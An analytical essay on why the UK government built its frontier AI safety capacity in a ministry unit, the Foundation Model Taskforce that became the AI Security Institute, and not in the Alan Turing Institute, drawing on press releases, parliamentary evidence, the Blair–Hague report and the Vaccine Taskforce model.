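# Why Britain built its frontier AI safety capacity outside the Alan Turing Institute

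## The Turing Institute, the Taskforce and the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into computers or make a biological weapon, and study ways to make such systems safer. It began in spring 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a small unit in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

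Britain already had a national institute for AI, the Alan Turing Institute, which had existed since 2015 and received its core funding from the state. But the government put the new work, with an initial budget of £100 million, in a ministry. The institute and the ministry differed in legal status, in how they received public money and in how they employed people, and most explanations of the choice draw on one of those differences.

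### The Turing Institute in early 2023

The Alan Turing Institute is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders and pays out no profit. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) founded it with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, and eight more universities joined in 2018. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* dates its current articles of association and the joint venture agreement binding its members to February 2024, but the charity and the company are the ones the founders set up.

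A board of trustees runs the Alan Turing Institute. Charity law obliges trustees to pursue the charity's own purposes, so ministers cannot give them orders or run the institute day to day. Ministers can influence it through funding. The science ministry (DSIT since February 2023) funds UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, and one of UKRI's councils, EPSRC, pays the institute's core grant. A minister who wanted the institute to take up a new subject could ask the funder to attach conditions to that grant, or could pay for a particular piece of work. Both methods have had some effect since. The institute credits its later change of strategy partly to EPSRC's conditions, and in spring 2025 its researchers carried out a six-week project on small language models at the government's request.

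Many of the institute's researchers were university academics who kept their posts and gave it part of their time, often with the title of Turing Fellow. Others, including a group of data scientists and software engineers, were its own employees, and its total staff numbered in the hundreds. The part-time appointments gave the institute reach across British universities, but they also meant that much of its expertise came from people who had duties to another employer.

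The Alan Turing Institute's founders wanted it to do research in data science, and later in AI, that would help with problems outside universities. They also wanted it to train people and inform public debate. Its work ranged from health and the environment to defence, and managers reviewed more than 100 projects when they assessed the research programme in 2024-25. The institute was interested in large language models before the government created its own unit. By the end of 2022 it had a Foundation Model programme, through which it was consulting companies, public bodies and possible users.

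### Foundation models, frontier AI and ChatGPT

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a very large body of data, mostly without human labels, that can be adapted to many tasks. The best-known kind, the large language model, processes and writes text. In *The UK foundation models opportunity*, Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023) named three differences from earlier AI: one model could do many jobs instead of a single narrow one, people without specialist skills could use it, and building it took a great deal of money, data and computing power. They estimated that training GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI released in 2020, cost between $5 million and $12 million before running costs, and they concluded that big technology firms had come to dominate the field.

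"Frontier AI" is a vaguer term. In 2023 officials settled on defining it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. Technology & Science Insights and Foresight's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a government foresight paper, repeats this definition. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 may therefore be ordinary now, and anyone who wants to study the frontier has to keep getting hold of new models, usually from the few companies that make them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledges that the term is contested and extends AISI's scope to narrow systems that could do serious harm.

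OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use through a web page, on 30 November 2022. A year later, in the foreword to the same DSIT paper, Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957. But government advisers had worries that did not depend on ChatGPT. The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that had advised ministers since 2019, used GPT-3 as its example in a draft memo of December 2022, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), and did not mention ChatGPT. Its members feared that Britain would come to depend on American and Chinese firms for a technology that its public services and security agencies would need. They thought that hostile states were probably already using language models for disinformation, and that new threats, such as automated searches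 for weaknesses in software, could appear within two to five years. ChatGPT probably did more to bring these concerns to ministers' attention than to create them.

### From the memo of December 2022 to the AI Security Institute

In its memo, the AI Council asked for a national capability in large language models and a plan to build it, but not for a new institution. It proposed research across universities, the Turing Institute, the government, private companies and ARIA, a new public agency for high-risk research. The memo came with no budget, and nobody was yet in charge of the work.

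The government created DSIT in February 2023. On 13 March (the date given in RUSI's *UK Integrated Review Refresh*), it published an update of its foreign, defence and security policy and announced a taskforce on foundation models alongside it. The taskforce's form was still undecided. In their April briefing, Lawrence and colleagues, a subgroup of the AI Council, offered to help refine its scope and listed seven functions for a national capability, ranging from rigorous testing of models to business growth, open research and national security.

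On 24 April 2023, the UK government announced a starting budget of £100 million for the Taskforce, which would report directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary. The Taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic. It was to spend its money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was mostly about economic growth, better public services and "sovereign" British capability. It also covered safety, chiefly as a way to give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt the technology. Doug Gurr, the chair of the Turing Institute, congratulated the government in the same release.

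The emphasis had changed by 18 June, when the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the months before an international AI safety summit that Britain was to host in the autumn. Hogarth, an investor who had co-written a yearly survey of AI, became chair. He reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary and had "delegated authority" to make decisions quickly. AI companies had by then promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. On 7 July, the UK government's *AI Council* (2023) announced that council members' terms were ending and promised a wider group of advisers to DSIT.

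On 7 September the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Donelan said in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the new name recognised the unit's role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described the chain of command more exactly than the earlier press releases had. Hogarth still reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, but the Taskforce was functionally part of DSIT. The department's most senior civil servant, the Permanent Secretary, was the Taskforce's Accounting Officer, the official who answers to Parliament for how a department spends its money. Hogarth called the unit a start-up inside government, a description that may have fit its closeness to Downing Street, but it was still subject to the usual Treasury controls and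 rules on conflicts of interest.

Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 26 October 2023, as Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The Taskforce became that institute, a permanent body, on 2 November, the last day of the summit. DSIT promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024-25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, rather than provide a new lump sum, as long as the institute could show a continuing need for it. Hogarth stayed as chair, and DSIT began to look for a chief executive. The institute remained a directorate of DSIT, with no trustees or statute of its own, and it was not a regulator. Its remit was narrower than the Taskforce's, covering safety research and model testing, while finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability stayed in DSIT as policy work. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches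 new AI Safety Institute* said that AISI would "look to work closely" with the Turing Institute.

By early 2024, almost eight months after Hogarth's appointment, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing, which checks models for dangerous abilities before their developers release them. The Labour government that took office that July renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to stress crime and national security, and left it in DSIT.

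Ministers chose a government unit in March and April 2023, when they described its job mainly as building up and using British AI. Its role in testing unreleased models developed later, between June and November. The reasons for testing models inside government may therefore better explain why the work stayed there than why it started there.

### Where AISI sits now

AISI probably now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, though official pages are inconsistent. On 22 July 2026, the Cabinet Office announced the break-up of DSIT in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) and said that responsibility for AISI "will move" to the Cabinet Office, but gave no date. Later announcements are consistent with the move. The Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)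 in September. In October, the AI minister spoke about AISI on behalf of the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Yet AISI's website still describes it as part of DSIT, including at the foot of the page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which its two directors published on 30 November. The website is probably out of date.

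The reorganisation also produced a new "AI Taskforce", which works on the government's general AI strategy from the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Despite the similar name, it is a different body from the 2023 Taskforce. Ollie Ilott, the civil servant who directed the 2023 body, also leads the new one, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

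### Three questions and five explanations

The government made three choices when it decided where to put its frontier AI safety work. It set up a new body instead of enlarging an existing one. It put that body inside government, though it could have used a new charity or a university laboratory. It also chose not to give the work to the Turing Institute in particular.

A reason for one part of the decision may not explain the others. If the work required secret intelligence, that would be a reason to keep it inside the state, but secrecy alone would not require a new unit, because GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, was already part of the state. If the Turing Institute was a poor fit, ministers could still have founded a second institute outside government, with better terms. Evidence that a new team hired quickly gives some support for creating a new body but little for putting it in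 a ministry, since ministries are not known for hiring quickly.

People have offered five explanations. The first, about speed, is that a new unit with the Prime Minister's backing could start, spend and recruit sooner than a charity with trustees, member universities and a grant from a research council. The second, about talent and salaries, is that few people knew how to test frontier models, AI companies were bidding for them, and they might join a small team in government when they would not join the Turing Institute. The third, about technical focus, is that too little of the institute's research dealt with the largest models for it to take the lead.

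The explanation based on access covers both classified knowledge and unreleased models. The state decides who may see classified knowledge, such as that about biological weapons, while a company can show its unreleased model to a ministry, a charity or nobody. A need for classified knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to work inside government than a need for unreleased models, unless companies trust governments more than they trust anyone else.

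The last explanation is trust, which could mean ministers' trust in the Turing Institute or the public's trust in AISI. Ministers may have lacked confidence in the Turing Institute's management or its ability to deliver. If so, that doubt existed before the decision and could have helped to cause it. Public trust in AISI, meaning whether people outside government believe what it reports about a model, could only form once AISI existed. In 2023 ministers could hope for that trust or cite it as a reason for the decision, but they did not yet have it. The two kinds of trust can also conflict, because direct control of a unit may reassure a minister but make a sceptical citizen wonder whether the unit would publish a finding that embarrassed the government.

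## The reasons given in government documents

The government has not published a full explanation of why it put the Taskforce in a ministry. The reasons are scattered across announcements, progress reports and evidence to Parliament, and ministers gave different ones as the Taskforce's job changed during 2023. Press releases are poor evidence of motive because ministers write them to persuade, but their dates show which reasons ministers gave when they made the choice and which they added later.

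### March to May 2023: British capability

The UK government announced the Taskforce in March 2023, in the part of its security policy review that dealt with "strategic advantage" over competitors. The government said that ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot, Bard, had prompted the decision. The new unit would bring together experts from government and industry, advise ministers directly and advance "sovereign capability" in foundation models, which roughly means the ability to use the technology without depending on foreign suppliers. The passage contains nothing about safety or the Turing Institute. One of the Taskforce's first tasks would be to draw up its own mission, so ministers had decided to create the unit and have it report to them before deciding in any detail what it would do.

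The UK government's April press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, cited research suggesting that wide use of these models could triple national productivity growth. It also gave the Taskforce a say in how the government spent a separate sum of about £900 million on computing power. Donelan called safe and reliable systems the greatest capability Britain could develop, but again presented them as a means to wider adoption. A month later, Scully (2023) said in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the Taskforce would develop several specific uses of AI, probably in public services and national security.

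Britain had not decided whether to build its own large model. When the technology news site Tech Monitor asked Sunak about a national language model, nicknamed "BritGPT", he would not commit to one and said the Taskforce would advise him.

Some of the work assigned in April suited a government unit, because ministers can ask officials to buy AI for hospitals and schools and steer a national computing budget much more easily than they can ask a charity. The work also included research on foundation models, which the Turing Institute could plausibly have taken on. The institute already had a programme on them, and Michael Wooldridge, its director of foundational AI research, was publicly arguing for a sovereign capability. He told Tech Monitor that the technology should not be "the exclusive preserve of big tech". Ministers did not explain in the spring why the institute would not do this research.

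### June to November 2023: safety

When the UK government appointed Hogarth as chair in June, it said the Taskforce's form, including the authority delegated to him, was meant to let it move quickly. Sunak promised that the government would "do things differently". For a while, the government described the Taskforce's job as both building British capability and the new priority, safety research. According to a notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's public register of contracts, the Taskforce paid £164,700 in July for four weeks' work on tests of models' cyber abilities. In the notice, officials still said the Taskforce would lay the foundations for using these models safely "across the economy".

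In September, Hogarth gave two further reasons in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report. He argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be marking their own homework. That is a good reason not to leave testing to the companies, but a university or a charity can be neutral too. His other reason was state capacity, the government's own ability to understand and act on a subject. DSIT had employed just one frontier AI researcher when he arrived, and he wanted researchers in government to have the same resources as those in the leading companies. Paying the Turing Institute would not have fully met this aim, since the expertise would have stayed outside the civil service. Security officials were also closely involved by then. Three of the first seven members of the Taskforce's advisory board held national security posts, including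 the director of GCHQ.

The older aims remained. In her September statement, published by the UK Parliament, Donelan listed safety research, stronger British capability and uses of AI in the public sector. Nine days later Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, narrowed the capability aim when he wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (Camrose, 2023) that the Taskforce was "not competing with the labs" in building frontier models.

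Sunak (2023) made the fullest case for working inside government in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October. He said that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and that they did not always understand what their models might become able to do. He also said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that only nation states had the "power and legitimacy" to keep their people safe. He was also explaining why he would not yet legislate, and offered building the capability to test models "within government" as an alternative to rushing into regulation.

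A week later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made the security argument more specific, saying that only governments could run national security tests because the tests required "very sensitive knowledge". The department also wanted evaluators who were publicly accountable and free of commercial pressure. It thought AISI could act as a trusted go-between for AI companies, since competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what they can tell one another.

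The argument from sensitive knowledge applies to only some of the work that DSIT then described. Officials planned to test four things: abilities that could help an attacker, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and signs that people might lose control of a system. Secret knowledge about weapons or cyber attacks is plainly relevant to the first, but much less relevant to measuring bias or manipulation, where DSIT expected to build on the work of outside organisations. So the argument supports a government team for the most sensitive tests, but other tests and basic research could be done elsewhere. DSIT did not discuss dividing the work this way.

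In November, Baroness Stowell, who chaired a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, asked the minister, Viscount Camrose, whether the government had moved towards putting safety first. He agreed that it had, but thought the earlier policy had stressed innovation more in tone than in content (Communications and Digital Select Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

### What the dates imply

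The arguments about neutral testing and sensitive knowledge appeared between September and November, months after ministers had settled the unit's form. The need to test dangerous models could explain the original choice only if ministers were privately planning a safety body while announcing one to promote growth.

A broad worry about security and dependence on foreign firms probably played some part in the March announcement, but a plan to test unreleased models probably did not. The announcement came in a security review, and the AI Council had warned about hostile states and cyber attacks three months earlier. Lizzie Greenhalgh, a DSIT official, told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that insights from the council and others had helped to drive the creation of the Taskforce. But the council had mainly asked for a national capability in language models.

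Speed and ministerial control fit the dates better, because ministers asked for direct reporting in March and for quick decisions by June. Camrose's evidence about the AI Council is the closest ministers came to explaining why an existing outside body was too slow. He praised the council's members but told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that its quarterly meetings had slowed the department down, since officials were always preparing for the next meeting or responding to the last. His evidence shows how impatient ministers had become with the usual ways of getting advice, but his criticism does not apply to the Turing Institute, which was a research organisation with its own staff.

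Donelan also stressed speed when she gave evidence to MPs in December, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). She said a law took about a year to pass, while new models would arrive within six months. She also said officials in Brussels expected their AI Office to need two to three years to become fully functional. She was comparing the Taskforce with legislation and a foreign regulator, so these comparisons do not show whether the Turing Institute could have started as quickly.

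In November the unit gave up its capability and public-sector work. The research and testing that remained looked more like a research institute's work than what the unit had been given to do in April, and ministers could naturally have moved it to the Turing Institute or a new charity at that point. But by then they had a security argument for keeping it in government, as well as a working team and promises of access from AI companies. Moving the unit would have put the team and the access at risk, whatever the merits of the Turing Institute.

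### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

Ministers had set up the Vaccine Taskforce, the new unit's stated model, inside the business department in 2020 to find and buy Covid-19 vaccines. Its first chair, Kate Bingham, was a venture capitalist who reported to the Prime Minister. *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, a 2026 commentary by Coleman and former Treasury adviser Ed Lawrence, attributes the Vaccine Taskforce's success to clear, measurable aims, powers that reached across departments, a ring-fenced budget, fast approval by ministers and a willingness to take risks. An official evaluation might weigh these features differently.

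The 2023 Taskforce most resembled its model in having a direct line to the Prime Minister. As a result, Sunak released Ollie Ilott, who had led his domestic private office, to direct the Taskforce, and the Downing Street data science team helped provide computing for its researchers. The direct line is also the feature the Turing Institute would have found hardest to match, because its trustees must put the charity's purposes ahead of a minister's wishes.

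The "delegated authority" was more limited than it sounds, since the usual government rules still applied, but officials worked faster within them. Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she had gone through every line of Hogarth's investments with him, and that DSIT had built a dedicated team to clear conflicts of interest quickly. For the July contract on cyber tests, officials used an existing framework agreement, a standing arrangement with suppliers. The notice on Contracts Finder shows bidding closing on 23 July and work starting the next day. One small contract cannot show how the whole unit ran, but it is consistent with political priority mattering more than special powers.

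The funding and the outside chair explain less about the choice of host. Ministers gave the Taskforce £100 million of its own, but in these documents they did not say the money was ring-fenced, meaning that DSIT could not move it to other uses. Camrose told the Communications and Digital Select Committee to expect about £65 million a year for AISI. A research funder could have protected a similar sum in a grant to the Turing Institute. Charities can also recruit chairs from business, so ministers did not need a government unit to get someone like Hogarth, who took the job unpaid.

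The analogy is weakest on goals. The Vaccine Taskforce could count the vaccines it had secured and the doses it had delivered. Nobody had an equivalent count for AI safety, and DSIT said from the start that AISI's tests would not certify any system as safe. In the second report of the Frontier AI Taskforce, Hogarth said he would hold the unit to account by tracking its researchers' combined years of experience. That figure measures what went into the team and is a poor guide to what it achieved. Outsiders could have checked the April target for public-service pilots, but Hogarth did not mention the pilots in either progress report.

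The two units also had different leverage over companies. The Vaccine Taskforce had a great deal of money to spend, and manufacturers wanted its orders. The AI taskforce had much less to offer developers by testing their models for danger, so it had to rely largely on goodwill. The Vaccine Taskforce approach suited the job described in April, which included plans to buy AI for public services, better than the job AISI ended up with. The Vaccine Taskforce was also an emergency measure, so it is a poor guide to where a permanent laboratory should sit.

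Even so, the analogy may explain much of what happened in March and April. The Vaccine Taskforce had been a unit in a ministry, so ministers who copied it would have ended up with another one, whether or not they had thought about the Turing Institute. On this account, they started with a form of organisation they believed had worked and fitted the subject to it. The March announcement fits this account well, because in it ministers created the unit and left it to propose its own mission.

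A Labour government used the same model in July 2026. In *AI to power change at the heart of government*, ministers said that the Vaccine Taskforce had shown what "an empowered unit" with clear accountability to the Prime Minister could do. The new AI Taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The unit also reports to the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and to the AI minister. Besides running AI strategy, it is meant to improve public services and encourage growth, much as the first Taskforce was in April 2023.

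The reuse of this model suggests that governments of both main parties choose it when they want quick results on AI, whether or not their aim is safety. It is only modest evidence about the 2023 decision, since nobody would expect a charity to run the government's own AI strategy. Naming the model also does not guarantee that a new unit will have the same powers. Coleman and Lawrence were still urging ministers to give the 2026 unit a ring-fenced budget, fast approvals and the right to direct other departments.

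### The Turing Institute in the documents

In his April 2023 welcome, Gurr, the Turing Institute's chair, said he looked forward to "continuing to work with all the relevant partners" on AI applications. In the same press release, Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, praised the Taskforce's funding. By the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce listed 11 partner organisations, including Faculty but not the Turing Institute. The others included the security firm Trail of Bits, the American research organisation RAND, and ARC Evals and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behaviour.

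The list shows that the Taskforce was willing to work with outsiders, including charities and foreign organisations, even on subjects close to national security. It chose mostly specialists in testing, security or the risks of advanced AI. The Turing Institute's absence is consistent with the view that it did too little work on those subjects, but does not show that anyone considered and rejected it. *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records Hogarth and Jean Innes, the institute's chief executive, as witnesses at the same session of the Communications and Digital Committee in September, so the two organisations were at least in contact.

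The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) named the Turing Institute once in its November paper on AISI, as one of several organisations whose work AISI could build on when testing for effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and loss of trust in institutions. It did not name the institute in connection with weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. This is slight evidence of how DSIT saw the institute's strengths, and the paper came more than seven months after the original decision.

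Innes also welcomed AISI at its launch. In a statement the UK government published, she offered the Turing Institute's expertise and pointed to Britain's record on AI "safety, ethics and standards". Neither she nor Gurr said in their statements whether the Turing Institute had wanted the work or whether ministers had asked it. The Turing Institute depended on a publicly funded core grant, and its leaders had little to gain from complaining in a government press release.

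### No published comparison of hosts

The government does not appear to have published any document comparing the Turing Institute with a ministry or any other possible host, and no freedom of information release containing such a comparison has come to light. The written answers by Scully and Camrose describe the Taskforce without mentioning alternatives. A parliamentary question in July 2025 concerned how the remits of AISI and the Turing Institute differed. The minister's reply, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (Clark, 2025), described the two bodies' work as "complementary" and did not explain why the government had separated it.

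None of the four accounting officer assessments listed on DSIT's page (2023) is about AI. In these assessments, which might be expected to include a comparison, a department's most senior official judges whether a project is lawful, proper, feasible and good value for money. The four cover a weather supercomputer, two broadband programmes and trials of 5G, and the latest dates from September 2022. However, the UK government's *Accounting officer assessments* explains that departments have to publish summaries only for projects in the Government Major Projects Portfolio, a list of the largest and riskiest, and the Taskforce may never have been on it.

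An unpublished comparison could well exist. Treasury guidance asks departments to weigh options before they commit large sums, and the Taskforce was subject to Treasury controls. Officials usually keep advice to ministers private, and freedom of information law lets them withhold much of it. But a business case might have compared ways of spending the £100 million without considering alternatives to the Taskforce itself.

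Ministers probably never held a formal contest between the Turing Institute and a government unit. The order of events is better evidence of this than the missing paper. Officials could not have compared hosts for a safety-testing laboratory in March 2023, because ministers had not yet proposed one. They could have done so before November, when ministers made AISI permanent, but DSIT presented that step as an "evolution" of the Taskforce and gave no public sign that it had considered another host. If there was no contest, the ministers' choice is weak evidence of how the institute would have done in one.

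## What advisers and witnesses argued in 2022 and 2023

People outside government argued about where the work should go, though ministers may never have compared the Turing Institute with a government unit. The AI Council wanted ministers to use the experts and networks Britain already had. Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, wanted them to take AI away from the Turing Institute and start again. In September 2023 the chair of the Taskforce, the new head of the Turing Institute and a leading member of the former AI Council answered questions together in the House of Lords. Nearly all these people had something to gain or lose, and most spoke after ministers had made their choice.

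### The AI Council's case for existing networks

In its December 2022 memo, the AI Council argued for a single large effort. Its members thought most kinds of AI called for skills in many places, but that developing large language models took a "critical mass of resources and expertise". British academics lacked the computing power of the big technology firms, and British start-ups could not raise long-term capital as easily as American ones. The argument for a single effort was awkward for the Turing Institute, which relied heavily on part-time appointments at many universities. But the shortage was largely of computers and money, which ministers could have given to the institute instead of a new unit.

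The council wanted the government to work with specialist AI companies that were "British founded, headquartered and owned", though it did not say who should run the effort. Council member Marc Warner's company, Faculty, stood to benefit from this recommendation.

The memo also listed four things that staff on the Turing Institute's own Foundation Model programme thought Britain needed: a large computing resource, core research on how to build language models, training such as a centre for doctoral students, and a way to involve start-ups. The council expected to develop these ideas at a meeting with ARIA in January 2023.

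These requests did not include testing models for danger, but they matched the sovereign capability that ministers said they wanted that spring. A lack of interest in large models at the institute therefore does not convincingly explain the original decision. Doubt about whether the institute could deliver is more plausible, since its staff were asking for computers and research capacity they did not yet have.

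In April 2023, Lawrence and colleagues gave a fuller account of what a national capability should do. They listed seven functions:

- **Scrutinise:** test what foundation models can and cannot do.
- **Steward:** set standards for responsible development.
- **Grow:** build up British companies, partly through public purchasing.
- **Promote:** encourage responsible use where society needs it most.
- **Innovate:** provide infrastructure for open research.
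- **Collaborate:** work with other countries.
- **Secure:** give Britain the AI it needs for national security, and the ability to respond to new threats.

AISI now works mostly on scrutiny and security. Lawrence and colleagues expected "the policy landscape", rather than one organisation, to deliver all seven functions. That was sensible, because ministers control public purchasing, while open research is better suited to a university or an institute.

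They also argued that existing networks would help the Taskforce start sooner, because it could draw on the researchers, companies, civil society groups and officials they had consulted in March. This argument works well for advice but much less well for testing, because a network of busy professors and executives has no staff who can spend a month trying to make a model do something dangerous.

In an annex, Lawrence and colleagues proposed an AI proving ground, which would be much closer to a laboratory. They based it on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which the United States set up in 1915 because it feared losing its early lead in aviation to Europe. NACA's engineers and pilots tested other people's aircraft rather than building their own, and worked with manufacturers to fix the faults. NACA had the world's most powerful wind tunnel by 1931 and later became part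 of NASA. A British equivalent for AI would be led by scientists and engineers of international standing and would test private companies' models.

The proving ground was the earliest of these outside proposals to resemble what AISI became, and it came two months before Hogarth's appointment. But its researchers would mainly have helped companies and the government use AI well, and Lawrence and colleagues wrote little about dangerous abilities. NACA was part of the American government, so the precedent gives some support for making the British version a public body. Lawrence and colleagues did not say where it should sit, and they did not mention the Turing Institute in the briefing, although the council had named it in December. Sir Adrian Smith, the institute's director, belonged to the council but not to the group of five who prepared the briefing.

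### The Blair and Hague report

Blair and Hague (2023) made the most prominent attack on the Turing Institute in *A New National Purpose*, published on 13 June 2023. They urged the government to wind down the institute's AI work and spend the money on a new laboratory. The institute would instead focus on digital twins, computer models that mirror a real object or system.

Ministers had announced the Taskforce three months earlier, so the report cannot have persuaded them to create it. Blair and Hague praised the government for setting it up and suggested how to strengthen it. They noted that, unlike the Vaccine Taskforce, it would have to work with much of Whitehall. They proposed that it spend an initial period looking for useful things to do, then ask the Prime Minister to approve its priorities.

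They wanted the unit's head to report directly to the Prime Minister and to hire a new team instead of inheriting an existing one. They also wanted to exempt the unit from ordinary Treasury business cases, which they thought required people to predict what a research project would discover. They pointed out that its £100 million was less than a tenth of Google DeepMind's annual budget.

Blair and Hague's main argument against the Turing Institute was that it lacked the right expertise. Until about a decade earlier, most British AI researchers had neglected neural networks, the technique behind today's models. Once neural networks became dominant, many senior academics were no longer close to the leading work, and most of the people who were close to it worked for technology companies. Blair and Hague compared this to the 1950s, when molecular biologists displaced biochemists in the study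 of life. They concluded that more money would not be enough, because the institute would have to replace too many of its people to catch up.

Blair and Hague said that the latest AI strategies of the Turing Institute, Cambridge University and the government all made little or no mention of large language models. They also said that the government's existing AI bodies lacked the expertise to scrutinise AI companies. If they were right, the civil service needed new people at least as badly as the institute did, so the government had a good reason to hire a new team, but not necessarily to put that team in a ministry.

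Blair and Hague offered little evidence about the institute itself, and no figures on its staff or research. For their claim that it had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge", they cited only a post from the Royal Statistical Society's data science and AI section, which argued that the institute had failed. Some specialists shared their view. The essay *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) quotes Martin Goodson, then of the same society, calling the institute "at best irrelevant" to modern AI in Britain.

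They also said that official advisers had missed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and its use in those models until ChatGPT made headlines. This was slightly unfair to the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute, which were both working on the subject by the end of 2022. But Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017, so a warning in late 2022 was still late. In its written evidence to the Lords in September 2023, *ATI response to large language models inquiry*, the institute said that AI researchers had been interested in language models for years before ChatGPT. That is true of the field, but the complaint was about the institute's own priorities.

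Smith called the comments about the institute "ill-informed" and told Times Higher Education that Blair's think tank had not consulted widely. The report's acknowledgements give that claim some support. Blair and Hague thanked 18 people, including staff of DeepMind, Faculty and research groups concerned with AI risk, and listed none of them as working for the Turing Institute. Smith also said that the government needed "a trusted adviser" on AI, that the institute was "uniquely placed" to advise it, and that ministers should invest significantly in AI research. By then, ministers had given that advisory role to the Taskforce. Smith was asking for a share of the role and more money, but he did not ask to run the Taskforce or offer to test unreleased models.

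### Sentinel, ARIA and Mila

Blair and Hague gave their proposed laboratory the placeholder name Sentinel. Its researchers would examine advanced models for safety problems, develop ways to contain them, and tell governments how fast the technology was advancing. They would also work on safer kinds of AI that companies were neglecting. Companies might give Sentinel the code and other details of their models, voluntarily at first and perhaps later because the law required it. Blair and Hague hoped that within five years it would serve as the "brain" of an international regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

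Much of this resembles AISI's later work, but Blair and Hague wanted a different kind of organisation. Sentinel would have had freedoms like those of ARIA, which Parliament had set up by statute at arm's length from ministers. AISI had no statutory basis and was not at arm's length from ministers. Blair and Hague also wanted a technical expert to lead Sentinel, such as the head of a leading AI company's laboratory, and they predicted that a "business-as-usual public lab" would fail.

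Blair and Hague's praise of Mila is another sign that they did not object to the Turing Institute's position outside government. Mila is a publicly funded AI institute in Montreal, then led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They cited Mila and EleutherAI, a group that builds open-source models, to argue that a small budget did not excuse the Turing Institute. One of the report's authors had helped to rank Mila 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers, though they admitted that such measures had significant limitations. Mila is an imperfect comparison because it does open research rather than secret testing, but Blair and Hague's praise shows that they thought a publicly funded institute outside a ministry could do first-rate work with the right people and leadership.

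Ministers followed only some of the report's advice, and had taken part of it before publication.

| What Blair and Hague wanted | Before 13 June 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Taskforce's head reports directly to the Prime Minister | Ministers had said in April that the Taskforce would report to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary | Hogarth reported to both |
| New legal freedoms and protection from Treasury processes | Ministers had announced neither | The usual Treasury controls applied |
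| An end to the AI Council | The council was still meeting | It met for the last time on 21 June |
| An end to the Turing Institute's AI work | The institute had a programme on foundation models | The institute kept working on AI |
| A laboratory with freedoms like ARIA's | Ministers had proposed no laboratory | AISI became part of DSIT |

DSIT was probably already planning to end the AI Council before the report came out, although this looks like the clearest case of the report's influence. According to the minutes of the AI Council (2023) for 21 June, the chair said that members would not meet again as a group, and a DSIT official then presented the plan for a wider group of advisers. The report had come out only eight days earlier, and departments seldom abolish a committee and design its replacement that quickly.

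At the same meeting, three days after the government announced Hogarth's appointment, officials asked members where Britain should focus its AI safety research and how best to pursue it. Members wanted more work across disciplines and wanted Britain to influence AI systems before companies released them. Smith had sent his apologies, and the minutes record no suggestion that the Turing Institute or any other body should host the work.

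### The report's authors and No 10

Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) wrote *A New National Purpose* for the two politicians. James Phillips had been a special adviser to the prime minister on science and technology, and was one of the "weirdos and misfits" that Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, recruited to No 10.

In *Mind games*, a magazine article published just before the Bletchley summit, Phillips (2023) recalled that his team in No 10 often spoke to researchers at AI companies and became increasingly worried. The researchers thought they were much closer to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened because they did not know how to control what they were building. He said concern over the speed of progress "lay behind" the government's decision to create the Taskforce.

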